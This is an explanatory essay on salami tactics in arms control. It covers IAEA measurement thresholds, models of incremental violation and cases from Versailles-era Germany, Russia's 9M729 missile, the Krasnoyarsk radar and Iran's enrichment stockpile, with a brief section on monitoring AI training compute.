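# Salami Tactics in Arms Control: Detecting Violations That Accumulate in Small Steps

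## Limits, monitoring and alarms

A state can break an arms-control agreement in one large step or in many small ones. Nuclear energy is the clearest example of the slow route. Nearly all countries have promised never to build nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their civil plutonium and uranium stay in civil use. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb. If a state took all 8 kg from a plant in one night, inspectors would almost certainly notice at the next stocktaking. It could take two-thirds of a kilogram a month instead and have the same 8 kg after a year, and each month's loss might not stand out from the ordinary error in the plant's measurements. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA calls the sudden removal "abrupt diversion" and the gradual one "protracted diversion". Gradual removal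 is an example of salami tactics, in which a state takes repeated steps that are each too small to provoke a strong response but add up to a large gain.

The monthly figure is plausible. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, examined reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The recorded and measured stocks at these plants normally differ by 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year separates roughly 800 kg of plutonium, so its yearly discrepancy is 4 to 8 kg. Cochran concluded that a state could take enough plutonium for a bomb from a pilot plant over a year, or from a large commercial plant in about a month, with little risk of detection unless somebody informed on it. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the state could take an amount equal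 to the entire normal discrepancy without being noticed.

### Limits and how inspectors check them

An arms-control limit bars a party from holding, building or testing more than a stated amount of something. The amount can be zero, as it is for nuclear weapons in most countries. It can be a number of missiles, as in the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia). It can also be the size of a single event, as in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which barred those two countries from underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

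Checking a limit usually starts with the state declaring what it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, measure samples and compare the results with the declaration. National intelligence (satellites, spies, intercepted signals) covers places that the state did not declare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed these methods across nuclear treaties and found no known major failure in the strongest version of each system. That record is based on a handful of known attempts to cheat, and it omits any violation that nobody discovered. Weaker early versions did fail. Inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a weapon while inspections were going on.

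Throughout what follows, the violator is the party that may exceed a limit, and the inspector is the party or body that monitors it.

### Two kinds of error

Even an inspector with full access has to work with imperfect measurements. At the end of each accounting period, the operator of a nuclear plant measures everything on hand and compares the result with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

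MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

A plant that opened with 50 kg of plutonium, took in 200 kg, shipped 190 kg and then measured 58.5 kg has a MUF of 1.5 kg. At a site that only stores sealed fuel assemblies, staff can count the items, and any figure other than zero points to a mistake or something worse. Where plutonium moves through tanks and pipes as liquid or powder, the IAEA expects a MUF other than zero even from an honest operator. For a plutonium reprocessing plant it expects a standard deviation of about 1 per cent of the material in the balance. (The standard deviation measures scatter: about two-thirds of results fall within one standard deviation of the true value.)

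Random error varies independently between measurements, so averaging repeated measurements reduces it. Systematic error is in the same direction every time, so averaging does not remove it. Suppose an operator weighs 100 drums on a scale with a random error of 0.1 kg per drum. Most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically off by about 1 kg. If the scale instead reads 0.1 kg low every time, the total is off by 10 kg. Systematic error makes a slow loss hard to detect, because a small constant error looks the same in the books as a small constant theft.

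Nuclear testing provides a real example of a large systematic error. The United States estimated the size of Soviet underground tests from seismic waves, using a formula fitted to explosions in Nevada and the Sahara. Hot rock beneath those sites absorbs much of the energy, so an explosion elsewhere can look far bigger than it is. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the formula gave 300 kilotons for a 1965 American test in Alaska whose announced yield was 80 kilotons. Setting off an explosion of known size at the site and correcting the formula to match would have fixed this error, but readings from more seismic stations would not have.

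Random error in the same measurements needs a different remedy, which is to combine independent methods. Analysts described the standard method as accurate to "a factor of 2", meaning that 95 per cent of the readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If each of *Z* independent methods is accurate to a factor of *K*, together they are accurate to a factor of *F*, where ln *F* = ln *K* / √*Z*. Two methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.6, and three give 1.5.

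### Where to set the alarm

Compliant plants also show discrepancies, so the inspector has to choose how large a discrepancy must be to raise an alarm. This detection threshold determines two probabilities. The false-alarm probability is the chance of an alarm when there is no violation. The detection probability is the chance of an alarm when there is a violation of a given size, so it is meaningful only when that size is stated.

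Suppose a reprocessing plant has 200 kg of plutonium in its balance, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, or 2 kg. If the errors are normally distributed, the probabilities for one accounting period are as follows.

| Detection threshold | False-alarm probability | Detection probability, 1 kg missing | 4 kg missing | 8 kg missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kg | 0.1% | 0.6% | 16% | 84% |
| 4 kg | 2% | 7% | 50% | 98% |
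| 2 kg | 16% | 31% | 84% | 99.9% |

Lowering the threshold from 4 kg to 2 kg raises the chance of catching a 4 kg loss from 50 to 84 per cent. It also raises the false-alarm probability from 2 to 16 per cent, or about one in six periods with no loss. Reducing false alarms without missing more losses requires better measurement. If the operator could halve the standard deviation to 1 kg, a threshold of 2 kg would catch a 4 kg loss 98 per cent of the time, with a false-alarm probability of 2 per cent.

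The 1 kg column is the relevant one for salami tactics. With the threshold at 4 kg, a violator who takes 1 kg in a period has a 7 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, not much more than the 2 per cent chance for an innocent operator. After eight such periods, the violator has taken 8 kg. To detect such gradual losses, statisticians have developed tests that add up the discrepancies over many periods.

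In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA put the usual false-alarm probability at 5 per cent or less, to limit the number of false leads its staff must investigate. To plan how many items to check, it used detection probabilities of 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low").

A systematic error can shift the effective threshold without anyone deciding to move it. In 1977 an American scientific panel accepted that the seismic formula overstated the yields of Soviet tests, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating them. Every Soviet reading therefore stayed too high, which had the same effect as a lower threshold. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine, sharp critics of the administrations involved, point out that with the best estimate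 of the correction, all the Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected from explosions of 150 kilotons or less.

### What the nuclear inspectors are trying to detect

Setting an alarm also requires deciding how much missing material matters and how soon the inspector must know. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for its agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. It gives no numbers for "timely" or "significant". An advisory group of technical experts proposed some in 1977, and according to Cochran it was careful to describe them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections.

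A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for processing losses. The timing goals for detection relate to conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal weapon parts if everything else were ready. The quantities and conversion times below are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of the glossary. The timing goals come from the 2001 edition, when the IAEA allowed longer detection times for states where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

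| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium oxide and other pure compounds | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
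| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235.

Cochran disputes both sets of numbers, though the agency has kept them. A state with separated plutonium could make the parts in less than the one month set as the goal; in 1945 the Los Alamos laboratory probably needed nine days or less to finish the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb. Cochran also cites earlier work in which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued for cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. If that is right, 1 kg of plutonium could be enough for a skilled bomb-maker, and the inspector in the plant described above would have a 7 per cent chance of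 noticing its loss.

The monthly and yearly goals apply only to abrupt diversion. To detect protracted diversion, the agency relies mainly on the material balance at the end of each accounting period. The IAEA defines protracted diversion as reaching a significant quantity within one such period, so a diversion that takes several periods to reach that quantity falls outside the definition. The agency does look for trends across periods and for growth in the running total of MUF, but neither edition of the glossary sets a time goal for detecting them.

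### Computing power as something to monitor

Some proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence borrow from this system, and they also need a quantity to measure. A common candidate is computing power, or compute. A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. Developers set these numbers by training the model. A program feeds in text or other data, calculates the error in the model's predictions, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats the cycle an enormous number of times. The whole process is called a training run, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. Each operation, such as one addition or multiplication, is a FLOP. For language models, engineers often estimate the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training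 data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take nearly six months to complete this run, and ten thousand would take about two and a half weeks.

Compute is an attractive target for inspection because the largest training runs depend on thousands of highly specialised chips in data centres, which a state could declare and inspectors could visit. Baker compares compute to plutonium and enriched uranium, which nuclear inspectors concentrate on because obtaining them is the hardest step towards a bomb. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large training runs would be no harder than what nuclear arms control has already managed. That preparation is considerable, and includes ways to check chips without exposing a company's data and a limited inspection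 system that governments could expand later.

The parallel between plutonium and computing power is weaker in some respects. Plutonium is rare and gives off radiation, while the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. An inspector can weigh stored plutonium, but can check a finished calculation only from whatever records were kept. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a limit in FLOP, which some laws already contain, would need regular revision.

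### Detection and response

An alarm warns the inspector that something may be wrong, but whether to act on it is a separate decision. A breach can go unanswered because it stays below the detection threshold and nobody learns of it, or because it is detected but stays below the response threshold, the size above which the other parties judge a breach large enough to act on.

The 1974 test ban included some of this tolerance. Nobody can predict the yield of a nuclear device exactly, so the two governments allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches of the 150-kiloton limit each year, a provision that became known as the "whoops" clause. The Nixon and Ford administrations also tolerated measurement error. According to van der Vink and Paine, they reasoned that a single oversized test that escaped accurate measurement would give the Soviet Union little military advantage, and that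 a sustained programme of such tests would be detected. A violator could not rely on random error to hide a breach, since it might make a 200-kiloton test look like 250 as easily as 150. This is a sensible argument for ignoring a single small breach, provided someone keeps count of the others.

In the nuclear safeguards system, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of selected member states, is responsible for responding to violations. Under the IAEA's 1972 text, the Board can act if the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, even without proof of diversion. The Board may then report the matter to the United Nations Security Council, among others, but the text does not oblige it to, and it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. Cochran doubts that the agency's staff could even finish their report, and the Board pass it on, before a state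 with plutonium metal could make the parts for a bomb, which would take days.

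## What salami tactics are

The phrase "salami tactics" comes from domestic politics, where it described moves that the losing side could clearly see. In the Hungarian election of November 1945, the Communist Party won 17 per cent of the vote and its main rival, the Smallholders' Party, 56 per cent. By June 1948 the Communists controlled the government. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, explained the method in a speech to party members, published as *How we took over Hungary* (1952). The Communists weighed the likely reaction to each demand and, where they could, started with a modest one. They asked for state control of the banks before ownership of the largest ones, and they took over industry in four or five phases, beginning with the mines. In March 1946, after a demonstration by more than 40,000 workers, the Smallholders expelled 21 of their own members of parliament. More expulsions followed,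 and the party began to break up.

Rákosi used the name for these expulsions, which cut a rival party into slices. The American magazine TIME, reporting on the speech that April, applied it to the growing demands ("thin slice after thin slice"). Arms-control writers use it in much the same way, for a violator that divides its own gains into slices. Rákosi may not have coined the phrase. *Salami and Reparations*, a history of the period, quotes a translation in which he seems to be repeating a label already in use.

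The Communists controlled the whole security police from its first day rather than gaining it in slices, and they had the Soviet army in the country. The Hungarian case is therefore weak evidence for the power of small steps alone, because opponents who saw the pattern had little means of stopping it.

The economist Thomas Schelling applied the idea to relations between armed states in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He began with a child whose parents have forbidden him to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in the water, then stands up, wades about at the same depth, and goes a little deeper. At each step he can argue that nothing much has changed. Governments have the same trouble as the parents, because nobody can define a commitment in every detail. No country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray across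 its border. Every commitment has a threshold below which it does not operate, and usually nobody knows exactly where that threshold is.

An intruder can probe for the response threshold at little risk. He stops a convoy or flies over a border, and if the other side objects, he says it was an accident. If nobody objects, he does it again on a larger scale and treats the earlier occasion as a precedent. Each tolerated step adds to the total and raises the threshold, so later steps can be bigger. Schelling thought the method sometimes failed. In his view, the Soviet Union misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba before the missile crisis of 1962.

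### When small steps pay

Schelling described the tactic without defining it. *Salami Tactics*, by the political scientist Richard Maass, defines it by four features. First, the two sides are in a lasting rivalry, in which each treats the other's gain as its own loss. Second, one side makes a fait accompli, a change made without the other's consent that the other must then accept or try to undo. Third, the change is limited enough that the other side would lose more than it gained by undoing it. Fourth, the side that made the change may do the same again. It doesn't have to actually do so, because Maass treats salami tactics as a policy, which a rival may stop after one slice.

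Maass then modelled the decision in two stages. A state decides whether to take a slice, which costs it *c* and brings it influence *i*, along with further gains *g* that it expects to follow. Its rival then accepts the loss or retaliates. A rival that accepts loses *i* and also runs a risk of later losses, which it values at *f*. Retaliation costs the rival *r*, inflicts a punishment *u* on the state, and reverses the change with probability *v*. The rival does better to accept when

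*r* > *v*(*i* + *f*)

or in words, when retaliation costs more than the present and future influence it can expect to save.

Suppose that the slice is worth 1, and that retaliation harms the rival by 3 and succeeds half the time. If the rival expects later losses worth 2, retaliation saves it 1.5 on average, which is less than 3, so it should let the matter go. If it recognises the slice as one of many and values the later losses at 10, retaliation saves it 5.5, so it should act. The slice is the same size in both cases and only the expected later losses differ, so a state that uses the tactic tries hard to make each step look like the final one.

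The model implies five conditions that favour the tactic. Maass illustrated them with the American acquisition of Florida from Spain between 1810 and 1819.

| Condition | Florida |
|---|---|
| Retaliation would cost the rival a lot (high *r*) | Spain's American empire was collapsing, and a war threatened to finish it |
| The change is hard to reverse (low *v*) | In 1818 American troops seized every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine |
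| The step is cheap (low *c*) | In 1812 one American agent and 79 irregulars took a border town and an island |
| The rival does not fear more of the same (low *f*) | Presidents disowned the men who did the seizing and offered Spain a firm border further west |
| The state expects further gains (high *g*) | Six years after renouncing Texas, the United States sought to push the border into it |

A state may also go ahead when it expects punishment. If a reversal would wipe out the later gains too, going ahead makes sense when (1 − *v*)(*i* + *g*) is greater than *c* + *u*. Maass explains Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 along these lines. Moscow probably expected sanctions, which Russia's prime minister later said had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015. But Moscow valued the naval base at Sevastopol, and nobody was likely to take the peninsula back.

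Maass chose both histories because they fitted the model's assumptions, so they illustrate it more than they test it. He also cites Dan Altman's finding that, since the First World War, states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by threat. That figure includes isolated seizures and doesn't show how often one seizure led to another.

### Three forms in arms control

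In this model, the rival always knows what has happened and just has to decide whether to tolerate it. Only some slow violations of arms-control agreements fit that description, so it helps to distinguish three forms.

In hidden accumulation, the violator takes amounts within the inspector's measurement error, as in the example of the state that removes two-thirds of a kilogram of plutonium a month. The other parties do not face a fait accompli, because they do not know that anything has changed. The violator has to stay below the detection threshold, and the inspector's problem is largely statistical.

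Schelling and Maass had in mind small breaches committed openly. For example, a state holds 2 per cent more material than its limit, files a declaration three weeks late, and keeps inspectors out of one building for a day. Everybody knows about each breach, but none seems worth a crisis. The violator has to stay below the response threshold rather than avoid detection, so more accurate instruments would make little difference.

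In lawful accumulation, a state builds up permitted materials, equipment and skills, without breaking any rule, until it could complete a weapon very quickly. The danger is a later breakout, which is a fast, open move from permitted activity to a weapon or another prohibited capability. Each lawful step shortens the time other countries would have to react.

The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter described this route in a 1976 article, "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules", which Zarate and Sokolski (2009) reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics*. Under the export rules of the time, a country without nuclear weapons could run reactors, keep the used fuel, separate the plutonium and store it, all for declared civil purposes. Nuclear cooperation agreements did not stop it from designing a bomb or testing the non-nuclear parts in the meantime. It could get within hours of having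 a bomb without clearly violating its commitments. Wohlstetter reckoned that this was closer than the United States had been in the spring of 1947, when American plutonium bombs were in pieces. Assembling one would have taken a skilled team several days, and the country had no such team.

Wohlstetter estimated the remaining work and its cost at each stage, in the prices of the day. Used fuel is intensely radioactive, and a plant to extract its plutonium needed shielding six or seven feet thick and cost $75 million to $100 million. Fresh fuel that already contained plutonium was far easier to handle, and a laboratory costing about $235,000 could separate 5 kg a day. A country that had stored pure plutonium oxide could turn it into metal in about a week, using a facility that cost $1.4 million. Yet many governments and companies regarded separating plutonium and reusing it as fuel as a normal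 part of producing electricity.

Suppliers considered each export separately. The United States limited the highly enriched uranium in any single research reactor it gave away, but set no limit on how much a country could collect from several sources. Between mid-1968 and the spring of 1976, it sent 349 kg of separated plutonium to West Germany and 104 kg to Japan. At 8 kg per significant quantity, those shipments come to about 43 and 13 significant quantities. Wohlstetter accepted that a state might divert a small percentage of such a stock within the inspectors' margin of error, but thought this much less important than the state's legal possession of the rest.

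A state that can build a bomb quickly does not necessarily want one. Around 1960 the British writer C. P. Snow warned that a dozen or more states might have nuclear weapons within about six years, but this did not happen. Wohlstetter concluded that such forecasts had counted technical ability and neglected motive. He still thought the stockpiles dangerous, because a state close to having a bomb needs little further reason to build one, and a rival's stockpile could be that reason.

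### Hard cases

A state that builds one large secret enrichment plant takes a single big step and relies on inspectors looking elsewhere. This is not a salami tactic, though it may be more dangerous. Adding up small discrepancies at declared sites will not reveal the plant unless its uranium comes from those sites. However, the state is using salami tactics if it buys parts for the plant a few at a time from different suppliers, so that no export office sees an order worth questioning.

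Drift is harder to classify, because writers disagree about whether the tactic needs a plan. The political scientist Robert Farley, in *Slice that Salami!*, argues that it requires planning far ahead and carefully assessing the opponent's commitment. Maass thinks opportunism is enough. In his account, Vladimir Putin would probably have preferred a friendly government in Kyiv to annexing Crimea, and turned to annexation only after that government fell. Even the original case may have lacked a plan. The historian Mark Mazower, in *Dark Continent* (1998), argues that observers of the communist takeovers in eastern Europe saw a tidy sequence of stages, although Soviet policy had been hesitant, at least before 1947. Rákosi was speaking as the victor and had reason to present the result as strategy.

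Maass's view is more useful for arms control. If a laboratory's managers exceed a limit slightly, find that nobody objects, and exceed it by a little more the next year, they are using a salami tactic even if nobody planned the total, because they chose each step knowing the result of the previous one. Farley's requirement works better as advice to anyone using the tactic, since misreading the opponent may start a war.

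An honest party whose scale always reads low can produce the same figures as a thief, but it gains nothing by this, so it is not using salami tactics. Honest parties also commit real breaches through poor training or careless records, and these leave excess material whatever anyone intended. A claim of error is weak evidence of innocence, because Schelling describes the pretended accident as a standard part of the tactic. The party's conduct after inspectors point out the problem is better evidence. An honest party can recalibrate the scale, give up the excess and let inspectors check both. If the errors continue and always benefit the party, the innocent explanation becomes hard to believe.

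Calling a series of breaches a tactic implies that somebody chose the steps and expected to gain from them, though not that anyone planned the whole series. An inspector can raise an alarm without assuming any of this, because 8 kg of missing plutonium is dangerous whoever took it and for whatever reason. As Wohlstetter pointed out, a government can also lawfully get most of the way to a bomb before deciding whether to build one. Intent matters most to the governments that must choose a response, because a careless party may need only help with its records.

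### The argument and its weak points

The worry about small steps rests on four premises:

1. Amounts below a threshold pass without an alarm or a response.
2. A party can repeat them.
3. Their sum can be large enough to matter.
4. The inspector, or the governments that would respond, judge each amount separately.

If all four conditions hold, a party can make a gain that matters without setting off an alarm or provoking a response. A remedy has to make at least one of these conditions false.

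For hidden accumulation, premise 1 is only roughly true, because random error sometimes pushes a small loss over the threshold. At the reprocessing plant, where the error has a standard deviation of 2 kg and the alarm is set at 4 kg, a state that removes 1 kg in each of eight accounting periods has about a four-in-ten chance of causing at least one alarm, if the errors in different periods are independent. An innocent operator has about a one-in-six chance over the same time, so a single alarm is only weak evidence that material is being removed.

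Better measurement and lower thresholds weaken premise 1 further, but mainly they force the violator to take smaller slices and more of them. For open breaches, Schelling suggested building a reputation for occasionally reacting when there is no need to, so that no slice is reliably safe. This will occasionally cause a quarrel over something trivial, possibly with a party that made an honest mistake.

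Rules about repetition, such as the yearly allowance in the "whoops" clause, counter premise 2. A treaty could also keep breaches from adding up by requiring a party to undo each one before the other parties excuse another.

Neither approach helps against lawful accumulation, because there is no breach to measure or count. The most direct remedy, which targets premise 3, is to change what the law allows a state to accumulate. Wohlstetter wanted suppliers to permit only activities that left time for a warning. Returning used fuel to the supplier would serve that purpose, as would banning plutonium separation and fuel that contains plutonium.

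Premise 4 fails as soon as somebody keeps count. Wohlstetter proposed judging a country's exports this way, by looking at its energy programme as a whole instead of licence by licence. The parties can keep a common record of open breaches and agree in advance on penalties for reaching a given total. An inspector can detect hidden losses by testing the running total of the discrepancies. The length of the count matters in every case. If it restarts each year, a violator can treat the year's allowance as one slice and take another the next year. A count that never restarts prevents this, but a running total of measurements accumulates errors along with any losses, so it becomes less certain the longer it runs.

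## Violations by small steps, from Versailles to Iran

Keeping count of small breaches helps only if the other parties can see them and are willing to act on the total. Germany between the world wars, Russia under a treaty on medium-range missiles and Iran after 2018 each went past a limit in stages. The Soviet Union broke a different treaty in the 1980s with one large building, and that case ended differently.

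### Germany, 1919 to 1936

The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, limited almost every part of its armed forces. The army could have 100,000 men and no tanks, heavy artillery or general staff. The navy could have 15,000 sailors, six battleships and no submarines. The treaty banned military aircraft. Allied control commissions had the right to inspect any place in Germany as often as they wished.

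*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) describes a long series of German evasions of the Treaty of Versailles, none of which had much military effect by itself. The army kept its general staff and called it the Troops Office. From 1925, designers at the arms firm Krupp, working under a false name, developed a family of tanks and labelled them light, medium and heavy tractors. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained secretly at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. By 1934 the navy had smuggled parts for twelve submarines into its base at Kiel, where they awaited assembly.

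Other steps were open, and some were lawful. The Allies knew that the police force remained above its permitted size and that the army kept close ties with large paramilitary groups. Krupp made artillery and tanks at plants it owned in Sweden and the Netherlands, which the treaty did not forbid. German firms designed submarines for foreign navies, and Spain, Finland and Turkey let German crews run the sea trials. The German case therefore combined all three forms of the tactic: hidden accumulation, small open breaches and lawful accumulation.

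The inspectors noticed many of the violations. In the early 1920s Britain and France twice threatened to occupy more German territory, and Germany cut its army to 100,000 men. In December 1924 the control commission listed what was still wrong, including the revived general staff, the training of volunteers, excess equipment and the police. Germany responded by proposing a security treaty for western Europe, which became the Locarno Pact of October 1925. Allied troops left the northern Rhineland three months later, and the commissions closed in early 1927 with most of the list unresolved. The League of Nations took over their work but, according to Koch and colleagues, did nothing.

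Lack of information does not explain this. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described the evasions in a speech to parliament. The Allies had long known everything in it except the cooperation with the Soviet Union, and the speech changed nothing. Britain regarded most of the breaches as unimportant and the treaty as too harsh. France took each breach seriously, but by 1925 it too was tired of enforcement.

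Once the inspectors had gone, Krupp moved its secret design bureau back to its main works in Essen, and production of forbidden weapons sped up. Hitler expanded the secret programme from 1933 and dropped the secrecy in March 1935, when he renounced the limits and announced an army of 500,000 men, five times the permitted number. Britain, France and Italy protested, but in June Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35 per cent the size of its own, submarines included. In March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, which the treaty had demilitarised.

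According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that the French army could have forced those troops out quickly. France badly overestimated German strength and would not move without Britain. In terms of Maass's model, Hitler made retaliation look harder than it was. Germany, which had hidden its strength in the 1920s, was trying to look stronger than it was by the mid-1930s.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

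The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km and never test or build another. They finished destroying the missiles in 1991. Inspections continued for another ten years and then ended, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date.

The first serious dispute was about inspections. In December 1993 Russia refused to let American inspectors use all their agreed procedures on a missile leaving the factory at Votkinsk. The two governments settled the dispute by replacing the right to image the contents of a missile canister with "selective imaging". In *The INF Treaty and New START*, a collection of articles highly critical of Russia's record, Schneider (2026) calls this a de facto amendment of the treaty.

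The INF Treaty ended over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. Dan Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had tested it. The treaty allowed either side to test a missile over long distances from a fixed launcher on land if it intended to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Each test had a lawful explanation on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

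A congressman asked about Russian compliance in 2012, but the State Department's report that August did not mention it. American officials first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013 and told their NATO allies in January 2014. Outsiders struggled to identify the missile. In February 2014, Schneider wrote that it was almost certainly the R-500, a related missile that Russia had first tested in 2007. The United States formally accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. By late 2018, according to Coats, Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile. Russia denied any breach and said the missile's maximum range was 480 km.

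The United States left the treaty in August 2019, more than six years after it first complained. Its departure penalised Russia only by freeing the United States to build similar missiles, and it did not remove the ones Russia had deployed. Russian officials had complained about the treaty since 2007, when the defence minister called it a "mistake" and a relic of the Cold War. According to Schneider, Russia did not simply withdraw because doing so would have brought international criticism and released the Americans from the ban, both of which a quiet breach postponed.

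### One large breach at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a national missile defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted the Soviet Union building one near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia.

American planners had thought such a violation very unlikely because it would almost certainly be detected. Koch and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders also expected detection but assumed that they could live with the American response. They misjudged that response, and the Reagan and Bush administrations demanded for more than six years that the radar come down, although America's allies doubted that it mattered much. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.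 The change of government in Moscow probably mattered as much as American persistence.

The radar was poorly suited to a violation by small steps. Even a half-built radar in the wrong place is a violation, so the builders could not stay below any threshold, and there were no later steps to distract attention from the first. The violation was also easy to reverse, because workers can demolish a building and anyone with a satellite can confirm that it is gone, whereas the Soviet Union could not have undone years of secret flight training.

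### Iran's limits and the first breaches

Iran's case is the best documented because inspectors measured nearly every step. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share, to less than 5 per cent for most power reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers (Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States) to limit its enrichment. The Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) gives the main terms. Until 2031 Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 202 kg of enriched uranium. Until 2026 it could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type and at its Natanz plant. It also had to stop enrichment at Fordow, a deeply buried plant, for 15 years.

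The negotiators used these limits to control Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal this was two to three months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, and the limits raised it to a year. Jon Wolfsthal, an official in the Obama White House, later wrote that the year was meant to give other countries time to organise a response.

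President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Iran observed the agreement's limits for another year, hoping that the remaining parties would make up for the lost trade. From May 2019 it abandoned the limits in five announced steps, roughly sixty days apart. It first stopped observing the limit on its stockpile, then enriched uranium to about 4.5 per cent, dropped the restrictions on centrifuge research, restarted enrichment at Fordow, and finally, in January 2020, gave up the limit on the number of centrifuges. Inspectors confirmed the first excesses within days, in July 2019.

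The steps then became larger. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), a research body funded by Congress, Iran began enriching uranium to 20 per cent at Fordow in January 2021 and ended snap inspections of undeclared sites in February. In April it moved to 60 per cent, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

The later steps were smaller than the percentages suggest, because most of the work of enrichment goes into removing the first large quantities of uranium-238. By the standard formula, if a plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, uranium at 3.67 per cent, the level the deal permitted, has already had about 60 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Uranium at 20 per cent has had about 90 per cent of that work, and uranium at 60 per cent has had about 97 per cent. The deal relied on keeping the quantity of permitted material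 small.

### The stockpile from 2020 to 2025

The IAEA reported the stock every quarter. In February 2022, Iran had about 33 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent and needed roughly 40 kg to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report Demonstrates Urgent Need to Restore JCPOA*. The February 2025 figure comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2025), and the last two rows come from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The final column gives the amount of uranium-235 in the 60 per cent material divided by the significant quantity of 25 kg.

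| Date | Total enriched uranium | Multiple of the 202 kg limit | Enriched to 60% | Significant quantities at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 2,105 kg | 10 | none | 0 |
| November 2020 | 2,443 kg | 12 | none | 0 |
| February 2022 | 3,197 kg | 16 | 33 kg | 0.8 |
| Late 2024 | 6,604 kg | 33 | 182 kg | 4.4 |
| February 2025 | 8,294 kg | 41 | 275 kg | 6.6 |
| May 2025 | 9,248 kg | 46 | 409 kg | 9.8 |
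| 13 June 2025 | 9,875 kg | 49 | 441 kg | 10.6 |

The first two columns of figures can mislead. A timeline by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that opposed the deal, puts the total stock at just over 3,200 kg in May 2021 (FDD 2024). The total was almost the same nine months later, but the stock enriched to 60 per cent had grown from almost nothing to most of the amount needed for a bomb. Anyone who tracked only the total would have concluded that Iran had paused.

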